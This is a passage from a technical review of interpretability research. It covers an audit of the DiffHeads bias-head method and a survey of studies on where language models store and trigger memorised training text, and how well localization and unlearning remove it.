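Alam then tested whether the head scores reflect answer length rather than bias. Choosing a group takes few words, while declining to choose usually comes with an explanation. In the Qwen data, unfair answers averaged 34.5 tokens and fair ones 104.8. Alam built a second map of the heads from the same scores, ignoring the fairness labels and comparing long answers with short ones. If DiffHeads measures bias, the two maps should differ.

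DiffHeads seems to have found heads that promote brevity. Across all heads, the fairness map correlated with the length map at −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. Nine of Qwen's ten highest-scoring "bias" heads were among the ten most strongly associated with short answers. The match persisted when Alam used only direct prompts, weakened the persona, or scored only the first 12 tokens of every answer.

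However, all of this evidence came from answers in which the longer ones tended to be fairer. To separate length from fairness, Alam put the same 60 questions to Qwen with two more prompts, one asking for a detailed explanation of the choice and the other for one short sentence. These prompts also produced long unfair answers and short fair ones. Alam kept the ten selected heads fixed and measured how their score varied within each prompt.

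| Prompt | Labelled answers | Correlation with length | Correlation with unfair label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 60 | −0.68 | +0.78 |
| Chain of thought | 40 | +0.22 | +0.62 |
| Verbose | 60 | −0.28 | +0.39 |
| Terse | 60 | −0.03 | +0.73 |

With all four prompts pooled, the score still correlated with length at −0.758. But within the terse prompt, length explained only 1% of the variation in the score, and with chain of thought the correlation was positive. Alam predicted before the experiment that the heads would track length, and reports that the prediction failed.

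The 1% figure is less decisive than it looks, because terse answers averaged ten tokens and varied too little in length for length to explain much. The better evidence is that the score still differed sharply between fair and unfair answers of nearly the same length. The averages for the different prompts also contradict the length explanation, because a head that simply responded to length could not produce their order. After Alam adjusted for the other variables, the terse and chain-of-thought prompts both raised the score, although their answers averaged about 10 and 384 tokens, while the verbose prompt, with answers of about 165 tokens, lowered it.

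Which of the four prompts produced an answer explained 64% of the variation in the score, while length and the fairness label together explained 52%. The prompts differ in wording, instruction position and requested answer format, and it is unclear which of these the heads respond to. In DiffHeads, most unfair answers come from one prompt style and most fair answers from the other, so comparing the two groups of answers partly compares the two prompt styles.

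### Bias or the naming of a group

Rejecting length does not establish that the heads respond to bias. Within each prompt the score does follow the fairness label, but the label itself may stand for something simpler. The terse answers divide as follows:

| Label | Names a group | Names no group |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair | 47 | 0 |
| Fair | 1 | 12 |

The phi coefficient, φ, measures the correlation between two yes-or-no properties:

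$$\varphi = \frac{47 \times 12 - 0 \times 1}{\sqrt{47 \times 13 \times 48 \times 12}} = 0.95$$

The zero in the table is true by definition, because an answer can be labelled unfair under Alam's rules only if it contains the name of a group. The 12 reflects Qwen's short refusals, which reject the premise without mentioning any group, as in "Leadership quality isn't defined by race". A head that helps to write the word "men" or "women" in any context would therefore get almost the same scores as a head that carries a stereotype, since only one answer in 60 could distinguish them. Length and the fairness label together explained 55% of the variation in the score, and length and the naming of a group explained 53%. The fairness label and the naming of a group overlap too much for this difference to be meaningful.

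Collecting more answers of the same kind would not help. A statistical correction would not help either, because removing the effect of naming a group would remove nearly all of the contrast. Alam suggests changing how auditors obtain the answers. An auditor could fix the candidate answers and compare the probabilities the model gives them, use the same prompt for fair and unfair cases, or compare only answers of similar length.

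Alam measured the overlap only for terse answers. A longer refusal can name both groups, as in "I don't think men or women are more trustworthy", so the overlap in Han and colleagues' data may be lower. But their judge also defines unfairness as choosing a group, which is hard to do without naming it.

Methods that use minimal pairs, sentences that differ only in a word such as "he" or "she", avoid the problem of length. Alam counts the method in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) among them, but argues that minimal pairs have a similar problem because the two conditions differ only in the presence of a gendered word. But that word is the cause the experimenter wants to study. The remaining difficulty is separating a stereotype from the ordinary processing of gender, which calls for a specificity test.

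### What masking the heads did

Even if the head scores are hard to interpret, they could still pick out heads that cause unfair answers. To test this, Alam masked the selected heads on 80 new questions with direct prompts. Han and colleagues do not say which layer's space the reference vector lies in, so Alam selected heads in two ways, once using the final layer and once using the head's own layer. In Qwen, the two resulting sets of ten heads had only two heads in common. Before masking, the rate of unfair answers was 0.762 in Qwen and 0.708 in Llama.

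| Model and reading | Unfair rate after masking | Change | Unclassifiable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, final layer | 0.775 | +0.013 | 0 of 80 |
| Qwen, same layer | 0.873 | +0.111 | 1 of 80 |
| Llama, same layer | 0.795 | +0.086 | 7 of 80 |
| Llama, final layer | 0.582 | −0.127 | 25 of 80 |

Alam excluded the last result because too many answers could not be classified. None of the other three selections reduced unfairness when masked, and the second Qwen selection significantly increased it. Masking did lengthen the answers in the two selections for which Alam reports length, from an average of 21 tokens to 47 in Qwen and from 27 to 60 in Llama.

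A null result from 80 questions might only mean that the test was too small. Alam checked this by swapping the fair and unfair labels and selecting heads the same way. Masking those heads changed the refusal rate in both models, so the pipeline can detect effects at this scale.

Alam also masked ten random sets of heads from the same layers as the selected ones. Once sets that produced too many unclassifiable answers were excluded, the unfairness rate ranged from 0.641 to 1.000 in Qwen and from 0.603 to 0.886 in Llama. A researcher who masked only one random set, the usual control in this literature, could therefore conclude that masking makes a model much fairer, much less fair, or neither.

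Random masking in Llama lowered the rate by at most 10.5 percentage points, while Han and colleagues report a fall of 29.5 points in one-turn dialogues. If random variation is similar in their set-up, their reduction is too large to come from a lucky random choice of heads. It could come from a better choice of heads or from damaged answers, and we cannot tell which from Alam's random sets.

The prompt had a much larger effect than any of the selected heads, so an auditor who reported only a list of heads would leave out the most important condition. In a separate test on Qwen, 96.7% of direct answers were unfair with the full persona and 18.0% without it. With an explicit instruction to be fair, 27.9% were unfair. With a neutral prompt, only 5 of the 60 questions used to find the heads led to unfair answers, too few for a useful comparison.

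Alam also did not find bias concentrated in late layers. On Alam's main reading, the last four layers held 6.7% of the total bias score in Qwen, where chance would give 14.3%, and 7.3% in Llama, where chance would give 12.5%. This contradicts Han and colleagues, who had described a small group of late-layer heads with disproportionate control, although their supporting test examined only the last layer. It contradicts Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2024) less directly. *Attention Speaks Volumes* had placed bias in roughly the last third of the layers, but it measured the model's attention to two people named in the prompt rather than head outputs. Strong attention to the two names may also show only where the model reads its options.

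### Damaged answers that count as fair

The excluded Llama result is the only one in which the unfairness rate fell, as DiffHeads claims it should. An auditor who looked only at that rate would have reported an improvement of 0.127, although 31% of the answers were unclassifiable. Alam attributes the improvement to damage to the model. That is likely but not certain, because Alam's automatic check for garbled text flagged only one of the 80 answers. The check misses many errors, but some of the unclassifiable answers may have been readable and evasive. In either case, a lower rate among the remaining 55 answers is weak evidence of what the model would have done on the other 25.

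An earlier test on Qwen shows the problem more clearly. Before masking, 98 of 100 answers were unfair. After Alam masked one random set of heads, 80 were unfair, 2 were fair and 18 were unclassifiable. Some answers contained repeated words, as in "People from the the north". The apparent size of the improvement depends on the denominator:

$$\frac{80}{100} = 0.80 \qquad \frac{80}{80 + 2} = 0.976$$

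The first calculation counts every broken answer as not unfair, which gives a large improvement on 0.98. The second leaves out the broken answers and shows almost no improvement. Alam mistakenly used the first in an early version of the analysis. But the second is not always enough. The Llama gain of 0.127 was calculated without the unclassifiable answers, so Alam also discards any test in which more than 20% of answers are unclassifiable.

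Han and colleagues' judge must label each answer "Fair" or "Unfair", and an answer that never clearly picks a group fits "Fair" better. Their tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge show that the masked models still worked on other tasks, but not whether the answers to the fairness questions, which determine the score, still made sense.

*Attention Pruning* (2025), which searches for combinations of heads to remove, notes that dropping heads lowers measured bias because meaningless text has little bias. Its search therefore also tries to keep perplexity low. An auditor needs to check more directly, by counting the broken answers on the bias test itself before and after masking.

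### One label for selection and evaluation

DiffHeads uses the judge's label both to select the heads and to decide whether masking them worked. Testing on new questions would not remove this circularity. If the judge wrongly labels refusals as fair, masking heads that help the model give a definite answer will look like debiasing on any set of questions.

The scoring formula contains a smaller circularity. The reference vector comes from the answer's first tokens, which the head helped to produce, so the head is scored on its agreement with a direction it partly set.

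Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Bias A-head?*, had dealt with a similar problem. They selected heads by their effect on the Sentence Encoder Association Test, which measures whether a model's representation of a word such as "doctor" is closer to male or female words. They then checked the heads with 500 sentences that paired a gendered word with a stereotype. When they replaced "women" with "men" in a sentence such as "women are emotional", attention to the gendered word fell significantly in the selected BERT heads but did not change significantly in the others. Alam notes that Yang and colleagues also measured the effect of masking with a separate bias test. The attention check is only correlational, but a head selected only because of a flaw in the first measure would have been less likely to pass it.

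The method of Adiga and colleagues is more directly circular. For each prompt, it searches for the amount of attention scaling that brings the probabilities of the two candidates closest together, then measures success by how close they are, so a reduction in measured bias is almost guaranteed. Their perplexity tests show that the model remains fluent, but not that it has become less biased by any measure other than the one used for tuning.

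### How far the audit reaches

Alam's audit used 60 questions to find heads, while the study it examines used 2,516. Alam replies that the head maps are reliable because maps from two halves of the data agreed at 0.95 or better. This agreement suggests that more questions of the same kind would select similar heads, but it does not show that Han and colleagues' questions would, since those cover more topics and did not use Alam's persona and labelling rules.

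Alam ran both models, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters, with their weights compressed to 4 bits, and did not test whether this changes the head scores. Alam alone did the human labelling used to check the rules. On 120 answers labelled without sight of the rules' output, Alam's labels matched the rules' 87% of the time. Agreement was 91% for answers that fitted within the 250 characters and 70% for longer ones, which masking made more common. When Alam corrected for these errors, the selected heads looked the same or slightly worse at reducing unfairness, although the correction relied on very few long answers.

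The most serious limit comes from the original paper. The 2025 version by Han and colleagues does not specify the reference vector or k, and its equation for choosing heads does not match its figure. Alam set k to 20, which left ten heads in each model after removing those that also ranked highly on fair answers. Two reasonable readings picked almost entirely different heads in Qwen, so a third might pick others that do reduce unfairness. Alam has shown that the published description does not determine which heads to mask and that several versions of it fail, but not that the heads Han and colleagues masked have no effect.

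The audit does not rule out that a few attention heads carry bias. Yasser and colleagues reduced gender bias in CLIP by ablating four heads, while ablating random heads from the same layers did not reduce it. CLIP chooses from a fixed list of occupations, so refusals or garbled text cannot explain the lower bias score.

Han and colleagues had apparently not replied publicly to the audit by early December 2026. They could settle much of the dispute by publishing the list of heads they masked and the answers the masked models gave. Other researchers could then mask the same heads, count the broken answers, and measure the bias with fixed answer choices instead of a judge.

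## How memorised text is triggered and where it is stored

Memorised text is easier to label than bias, because an auditor who has the training data can compare the model's output with it word for word. The auditor can prompt the model to find out whether someone could recover private or copyrighted text, but also wants to know the route from prompt to text, because it affects how a developer can fix the problem. A developer could monitor or disable a single component that starts every copied passage, but blocking one route achieves little if many prompts reach the same text through different parts of the network.

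### Measuring memorisation

A training sequence is usually counted as memorised if it is k-extractable, meaning that when the model is prompted with the sequence's first k tokens, it reproduces the following tokens exactly under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Studies of Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, usually prompt with 32 tokens and check the next 32. Studies of GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, prompt with 50 tokens and check the next 50.

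The memorisation score gives partial credit:

$$\text{memorisation score} = \frac{\text{number of positions } i \text{ where } x_i = y_i}{n}$$

Here xᵢ is the i-th token the model generates, yᵢ is the i-th token of the continuation in the training text, and n is the length of that continuation. Suppose the training text continues "was born in Vienna in 1907" and each word is one token. A model that writes "was born in Vienna in 1908" scores 5/6, or 0.83, and the sequence does not count as extractable. A model that writes "was also born in Vienna in" scores 1/6 because the extra word shifts every later word by one position, although the output still reveals where the person was born.

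Both measures miss near-copies, and greedy decoding also misses text that the model produces only sometimes. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) explains that choosing the most probable token at each step can lead to a continuation that is less probable overall than the memorised one. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, calculate the probability that random sampling would produce the whole continuation. This is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so 50 tokens at 0.95 each give 0.08, or about one attempt in 13. For a known text, the calculation takes one forward pass and no circuit analysis.

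Their example is a passage from *The Great Gatsby* in Llama 1 13B. Greedy decoding produced a slightly altered copy, so the exact-match test recorded no memorisation. Yet the probability of generating the exact passage was 0.143, and including two near-copies raised the total to at least 0.358. When Cooper and colleagues accepted near-copies for OLMo 2 32B, the share of Wikipedia sequences they counted as extractable rose from 1.42% to 2.57%.

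The exact-match criterion is also fragile. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, could not reproduce 10–20% of the sequences they took from a published list of 32-extractable text. Only a small fraction of tokens differed, and they suspect the cause was small numerical differences in hardware and software.

Extractable text is not necessarily sensitive. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, found that code and other strictly structured text made up 75% of the memorised sequences they sampled from Pythia 1B. The number of extracted sequences is therefore a poor measure of privacy risk unless someone has read them.

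### One head, or states spread over the prompt

An early attempt to locate whole memorised passages pointed to a single attention head. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) compared 442 paragraphs that GPT-Neo 125M completed exactly with 12,422 that it reproduced for at most ten tokens. They replaced the tokens of each prompt one at a time with random ones. Sometimes changing a single distinctive word was enough to disrupt the memorised text. In one paragraph, replacing "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, shortened the exact match from 50 tokens to 5.

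On average, though, memorised paragraphs were harder to disrupt than the others. The model's greater confidence on memorised text may explain this. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) reports that in Pythia 2.8B, the average gap between the two highest logits was 8.79 on memorised text and 2.01 on other text. The study did not match the two sets for predictability, so some of the gap may come from boilerplate that any good model would complete confidently.

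Stoehr and colleagues then used gradients to find the weights that most affected the paragraphs' probability. For memorised paragraphs, the gradients were concentrated in the lower layers, and attention head 2 in layer 1 stood out. This head attends mainly to rare tokens, with a correlation of −0.97 between its attention to a token and how common that token is. They suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare tokens to look it up.

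That correlation was calculated over all the paragraphs, memorised or not, so the head probably attends to rare words in any text. Activation patching also identified different components from the gradient-based method. The head may well contribute to recall, but the evidence does not show that it specialises in recall.

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, could test this more directly because they controlled which passages the model was trained on. They continued training two copies of a Pythia checkpoint on the same data, but to one copy's data they added passages published after Pythia's training data was collected. The other copy served as a control, showing what the model would write without training on those passages.

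The control correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the memorised passages, so that share of the apparent recall was ordinary prediction. To see what the memorised tokens depended on, Huang and colleagues replaced the residual stream at one prompt position and layer at a time with values from random text. Some tokens depended on the words just before them rather than on the prompt states, as a closing bracket depends on an opening one. Most of the others depended on states in the middle layers, and no single position held the whole passage.

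They also copied internal states from the model that had memorised the passages into the control. This could make the control write the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four. In most layers, more than half of the successful interventions still worked when the control processed the copied input with its own weights, which had never learned the passage. In a few low layers the share was only about 30%, which suggests that those layers hold some of the memorised information. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports a similar overlap in models that had memorised wrong answers in a reasoning task. The circuits for solving the task appeared to be subsets of those for producing the memorised answers.

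Both sets of experiments therefore suggest that the lower layers play a role in memorisation, but Huang and colleagues found no component that an auditor could remove without also affecting ordinary language use.

### Finding where recall begins

In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for circuits when GPT-Neo 125M starts to recite memorised text. They began with about 16 million Wikipedia excerpts of 100 tokens and kept the 4,047 with a memorisation score of exactly 1. For each excerpt, they shortened the prompt until the output stopped resembling the training text, using a threshold of 0.3 on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share.

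The divergence point is where the output changes. If a prompt stops there, the model's most likely next token leads away from the training text, but adding the token from the training text makes the model recite again. Lasy and colleagues built two sets of contrasting prompts from these shortened versions.

| Dataset | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation Decision | The shortened prompt: "Kim Woon-sung … is a South Korean fencer". The model continues with "who", but the training text has a full stop. | A similar sentence that the model has not memorised: "Seong Nak-gun … is a South Korean sprinter". The model continues with a full stop. |
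| Branch Comparison | The shortened prompt plus the real next token: "Marek … is a Polish weightlifter." The model continues with "He". | The same prompt plus the model's own choice: "Marek … is a Polish weightlifter who". The model continues with "competed". |

They ranked the edges with EAP-IG and looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. The table shows the results of patching corrupted values into the clean prompts. The "memorised token" is the one in the training text, and the "difference" is its logit minus the logit of the model's own choice.

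| Dataset | Measure used to rank edges | Measure used to test the circuit | Edges | Share of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Difference | Difference | 141 | 0.43% |
| Decision | Memorised token's logit | Difference | 332 | 1.02% |
| Decision | Memorised token's logit | Memorised token's logit | 1,923 | 5.92% |
| Decision | Difference | Memorised token's logit | 3,769 | 11.60% |
| Branch | Memorised token's logit | Memorised token's logit | 78 | 0.24% |
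| Branch | Memorised token's logit | How often the memorised token ranks first | 14 | 0.04% |

The size of the Decision circuit varied 27-fold with the same model, prompts and algorithm. This may be because the circuits had to pass different tests. Corrupting the whole model raised the memorised token's logit by about 2.1 and lowered its rival's by about 3.6, so nearly two thirds of the change in the difference between them came from suppressing the rival. A small circuit can therefore score well on the logit difference without raising the memorised token's logit much. The test for the 14-edge circuit was even easier, since the circuit only had to push the memorised token out of first place.

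Random sets of edges had a faithfulness close to zero, so the ranking found edges that matter for these prompts. Lasy and colleagues were sceptical of a 14-edge circuit and ran further checks on the smaller circuits.

### How well the circuits transfer

Lasy and colleagues tested each dataset's circuits on the other dataset. Corrupting the 141-edge Decision circuit on the Branch prompts reduced how often the model chose the memorised token from 97% to 13%, the same as corrupting every edge. On the Decision prompts, a 141-edge Branch circuit reached a faithfulness of only 0.73, and the 14-edge Branch circuit reached 0.41. The 14-edge circuit lowered the memorised token's logit from 11.7 to 8.7, whereas starting recall requires raising it. They conclude that circuits that can start recall can also sustain it, but circuits that only sustain recall cannot start it.

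Part of this asymmetry may come from the scoring. The Decision circuit was judged by how often the memorised token ranked first, the easy test that 14 edges could pass, while the Branch circuits were judged by the difference in logits.

They also tested both circuits on Branch prompts from three other sources. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the model chose the memorised token. "Blocked" means they corrupted the circuit while the model was on the memorised path, and "induced" means they gave the circuit clean values while the model was on the other path.

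| Source | Memorised path, intact | Blocked, 14 / 141 edges | Other path, intact | Induced, 14 / 141 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 77.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 | 9.9 | 31.5 / 50.0 |
| Enron emails | 86.4 | 20.5 / 3.3 | 19.6 | 22.8 / 51.5 |
| Common Crawl | 90.5 | 4.5 / 5.2 | 5.2 | 23.8 / 47.4 |

The appendix gives 8.15% instead of 23.8% for inducing recall on Common Crawl with 14 edges, but its table shows that 8.15% is how often the model chose the other path's token.

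Blocking recall worked on every source, but inducing it worked only partly. Lasy and colleagues infer that the mechanisms that prevent memorisation are general and those that cause it depend on the context. But blocking may work on every source because it damages the output. With the 14-edge circuit corrupted on Common Crawl, the model chose the memorised token on 4.5% of prompts, the other path's token on 18.0%, and neither on at least 77%. With the whole model corrupted, it chose the other path's token on 82% of prompts.

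The circuits also failed when Lasy and colleagues replaced the matched values with zeros or averages. The Decision circuit then moved the difference in logits to between 1.0 and 2.4, compared with 4.1 under ordinary patching. With the Branch circuit, the model chose the measured token on at most 0.15% of prompts, whether the measured token was the memorised one or the other one. Lasy and colleagues attribute these failures to activations unlike any the model normally processes, and accept that the circuits depend heavily on the crafted pairs.

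The prompt pairs have a more basic problem. Neither prompt in the Decision example leads to recall. The clean prompt leads away from the memorised passage, and the corrupted one is an unmemorised sentence that happens to continue with the same token. The circuit may therefore explain only why the model puts a full stop after "sprinter". In the Branch example, "He" is a natural word after a full stop and makes no sense after "who", so the 14 edges might only carry the last token forward. Using the same kind of pairs built from sentences the model had never memorised would test this, but Lasy and colleagues do not report such a control.

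### A compact trigger and spread-out storage

Lasy and colleagues found memorisation easy to disrupt, while Stoehr and colleagues had found it hard. To reconcile these results, Lasy and colleagues suggest that a compact trigger circuit controls when the model uses memorised text, while the text itself is spread throughout the model. They think safeguards that target the trigger might work better.

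If they are right, disabling a small part of the model should stop it from reciting many unrelated passages, but other routes to the stored text might remain. Huang and colleagues offer some support for the second prediction. After GPT-Neo 125M had undergone two unlearning methods meant to remove passages, rewording or shifting the prompts raised the share of those passages that the model reproduced in full from 22% to 56%. Blocking particular prompts is therefore not enough, but a compact trigger is still possible because many prompts could pass through the same components.

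Eichin and colleagues studied how memorisation develops during training in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They separated recited sequences, which appear more than five times in the training data, from recollected ones, which appear up to five times. Both terms come from an earlier taxonomy by Prashanth and colleagues. They excluded code and text with internal repetition, then compared 32 sequences of each kind with 64 that the model had not memorised. For each sequence x they measured how much a given part of a training update changed the model's loss, which is lower when the sequence is more probable:

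$$I(x) = -\,\lVert \Phi(x) \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert \, \cos(\Phi(x), u)$$

Here u is the amount that training subtracts from the weights because of one source, such as the sequence itself or the rest of the training data. Φ(x) is the gradient of the sequence's loss, averaged over the update. The cosine between the two is their alignment, and a positive alignment means the update makes the sequence more probable.

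In Pythia 1B, alignment with a sequence's own updates was 0.3–0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for unmemorised ones. Updates from other training data worked against the recited sequences, especially in the lowest four layers, but had little net effect on the recollected ones. This would explain why recited text needs repetition, since the rest of training keeps overwriting it. These influences were spread across the model but strongest in the lower layers, and alignment with a sequence's own updates was highest in the MLPs. This fits the view that memorised text is stored throughout the network, with more of it in the lower layers. Eichin and colleagues simulated the updates from saved checkpoints because they did not have the full training record.

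They also found that zeroing head 0 in layer 0 of Pythia 1B left only 6 of the 64 memorised sequences extractable, while zeroing most of the other heads they tried had little effect. This head looks like a trigger, but zeroing it also raised the loss on unmemorised text by about 0.25, a 28% increase in perplexity. Exact copying is very sensitive to such damage. If a damaged model still picked the right token 93% of the time, with errors at random, it would complete only about 10% of 32-token passages, close to the 6 in 64 that remained extractable.

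The head may therefore serve a general function that recitation depends on. Eichin and colleagues did not try other prompts after removing it, so the experiment cannot show whether the text was still stored. The same search found no single head with this effect in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more. It tested heads one at a time and only in three layers, so backup heads could have masked a trigger, but for now the evidence for a compact trigger comes only from small models.

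### Guessed and recalled text

Some disagreement about where memorised text is stored may arise because there are different kinds of it. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) trained small image-recognition networks to classify the attention patterns of three Pythia models. They reasoned that if two kinds of memorised text depend on different mechanisms, a classifier should be able to tell them apart. They scored each taxonomy, or way of dividing memorised text into classes, by the F1 score of its worst class. F1 combines the share of the classifier's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

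The older taxonomy, with separate classes for recited and recollected text, scored 64.7%. A simpler division into unmemorised, guessed and recalled text scored 89.0%, and it kept a clear lead after an adjustment for having fewer classes. Guessed text is text the model can largely work out from the prompt, such as a list that counts upwards. Recalled text is all other extractable text.

For guessed text, the classifiers relied on attention in the lower layers, often to repeated material in the prompt. For recalled text, they relied on attention in the last layers to the few tokens just before the one being written. Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the samples in Stoehr and colleagues' dataset were code, which is easier to guess because of its strict syntax, so they doubt that the head in layer 1 matters for all memorised text.

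That cannot explain the low-layer result of Eichin and colleagues, who excluded code. But the two studies measured different things. Eichin and colleagues tracked changes to the weights, while Dentan and colleagues looked only at attention and did not ablate anything. The model could store a passage mainly in the lower MLPs and still use late attention to write it out.

Dentan and colleagues also argue that memorisation from a few exposures is an illusion. Huang and colleagues had reached a similar view after seeing a 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduce only about 12 tokens of a passage it had seen once. They also found that 54% of the apparently rare memorised sequences they examined followed templates and 21% were variants of other text. Eichin and colleagues counted only exact repetitions, so near-copies elsewhere in the data may have helped preserve their recollected sequences. An auditor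 who finds that a model has memorised a supposedly unique record should therefore search the training data for near-copies.

The trigger may also differ between kinds of text. Chen, Han and Miyao ablated attention heads one at a time and compared the most important fifth of heads across passages. In OLMo 3 32B, these sets overlapped by 97% for two passages from the same domain, but by only 22% on average across domains, where chance would give 11%. About 1.4% of heads were important in every domain. They did not repeat the ablations on unmemorised text, so these heads may matter for any text in those domains, memorised or not. Their printed formula gives a head a higher score when ablating it changes less of the passage, which is the reverse of the paper's description. If they used the formula as printed, the overlaps are between the least important heads.

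## Whether localization finds and removes memorised data

Studies have located memorised text in different parts of language models, from single attention heads in the lowest layers to MLPs throughout the network. These results are hard to check because nobody knows in advance where a trained model stores a given text. Researchers can instead write new information into weights they have chosen and test whether a localization method finds those weights. They can also delete the parts a method has located and check what the model forgets.

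### Planted sentences and deleted passages

For the INJ (injection) benchmark in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the COVID-19 virus, which was too recent to be in the models' training data. For each sentence, they picked a random 0.1% or 1% of a model's MLP neurons and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model could recite the sentence. A localization method then had to find those neurons.

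Chang and colleagues' DEL (deletion) benchmark uses passages that the models had memorised in ordinary training, about 500 for each Pythia model. They set the located neurons to zero and measured how many tokens of the passage the model still predicted correctly when given the true preceding text. They repeated the measurement on the other memorised passages, which a precise deletion would leave intact.

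The table shows the results for Pythia 6.9B. The "found" columns give the percentage of planted neurons that a method found when it selected 0.1% or 0.5% of the neurons in each layer, with 0.1% planted. The "lost" columns give the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, after zeroing 0.5% of the neurons in each layer.

| Method | Found, naming 0.1% | Found, naming 0.5% | Lost on the target | Lost on other passages |
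|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 46.4 | 82.3 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 48.5 | 71.0 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 29.3 | 39.6 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activation strength | 34.0 | 59.5 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Hard Concrete and Slimming learn a mask over all the neurons at once, keeping as few as possible while the model can still reproduce the passage. The other methods score neurons one by one. All of them did far better than chance, so localization can find neurons that contribute to memorisation. But even with the best method, the model still predicted about 42% of the target's tokens, and its accuracy on other passages fell. When Chang and colleagues zeroed five times as many neurons with Hard Concrete, the drop in accuracy on the target roughly doubled, from 29.2 to 57.7 points, while the drop on other passages nearly quadrupled, from 3.8 to 14.7.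 Deleting the rest of the passage would probably damage other passages even more.

In GPT-2 XL, erasing one passage tended to damage related ones. Erasing one mailing address also made the model forget other addresses, and there was similar overlap among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either the method failed to separate the neurons for each passage, or the model uses the same neurons for related passages. Chang and colleagues could not tell which, but either way an auditor would be wrong to report that the neurons store only one particular address.

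Zeroing the same number of neurons in a single layer of GPT-2 XL, instead of spreading them over 47 layers, erased less of the target in every layer except layer 1, where it also badly damaged the other passages. The scores on planted sentences may therefore overstate how well the methods work, because planting confines a sentence to far fewer neurons than ordinary training seems to use. The scores may also understate it, because some of the neurons chosen for planting may have contributed nothing to the recitation, leaving nothing there to find.

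### Planted personal data in larger models

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted personal data in OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters during a longer training run that also included ordinary text. They used 1,200 profiles of fictional people, with details such as email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licences, and split them into six groups. Each group's data could change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights, while the ordinary text could change all the weights.

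Boglioni and colleagues then applied unlearning methods, which are procedures for removing particular information from a trained model. The methods were supposed to remove what the model knew about people from three of the groups and preserve what it knew about people in the other three. To measure whether a method had changed the right weights, the researchers scored each weight on how unlearning changed it. They calculated the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the planted set scores higher than a randomly chosen weight from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is what chance would give.

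AlphaEdit rewrites MLP weights in a few early layers, and MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change. SimNPO trains the model to make the unwanted answers less probable. The "oracle" uses a simpler form of this training, but it is given the location of the weights that hold the data and changes only those. The results below are for email addresses in the 7-billion-parameter model. MMLU tests general knowledge.

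| Method | Tokens of unwanted answers still right (%) | Tokens of other answers still right (%) | Change in MMLU | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 1.6 | 100 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 9.8 | 100 | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| Oracle | 1.6 | 100 | −1.5 | 0.911 |

MemFlex looks as good as the oracle on outputs alone, but its changes were no more concentrated in the right weights than expected by chance. It also did damage that this accuracy measure misses. The model still ranked the right tokens first for the people it was meant to remember, but the probability it gave their answers fell to about zero, compared with 99.9% for the oracle.

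An AUC near 0.5 is limited evidence about circuits because the planted weights are scattered at random. A method that correctly picked out an important attention head would still find mostly unplanted weights inside it. Boglioni and colleagues also did not run a circuit search, and AlphaEdit's layers came from earlier work.

In a more practical test, a resurfacing attack, Boglioni and colleagues briefly trained each "unlearned" model to answer questions about different people, then tried 200 times to extract each of 100 supposedly forgotten profiles. For email addresses, the models edited with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many profiles, the SimNPO model leaked fewer and the oracle leaked the fewest. They take this as evidence that precise changes erase information while imprecise ones only hide it.

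Their other results support this less well. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, despite an AUC of about 0.51. After MemFlex was applied, the larger model leaked no phone numbers. The oracle also had an advantage it would not have in an ordinary model, because training had put the data to forget and the data to keep in separate weights. A useful control would restrict the oracle's training method to the same number of wrong weights, to show whether knowing the location helped or whether changing fewer weights was enough.

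### Edits that work in the wrong place

There was earlier evidence that a change can succeed without hitting the place where a model stores the information. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence and then restores the clean activations in a few layers at a time. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The tracing effect is the share of this loss that the restoration repairs:

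$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.462, an invented figure, the effect would be 0.461/0.922, or 0.5.

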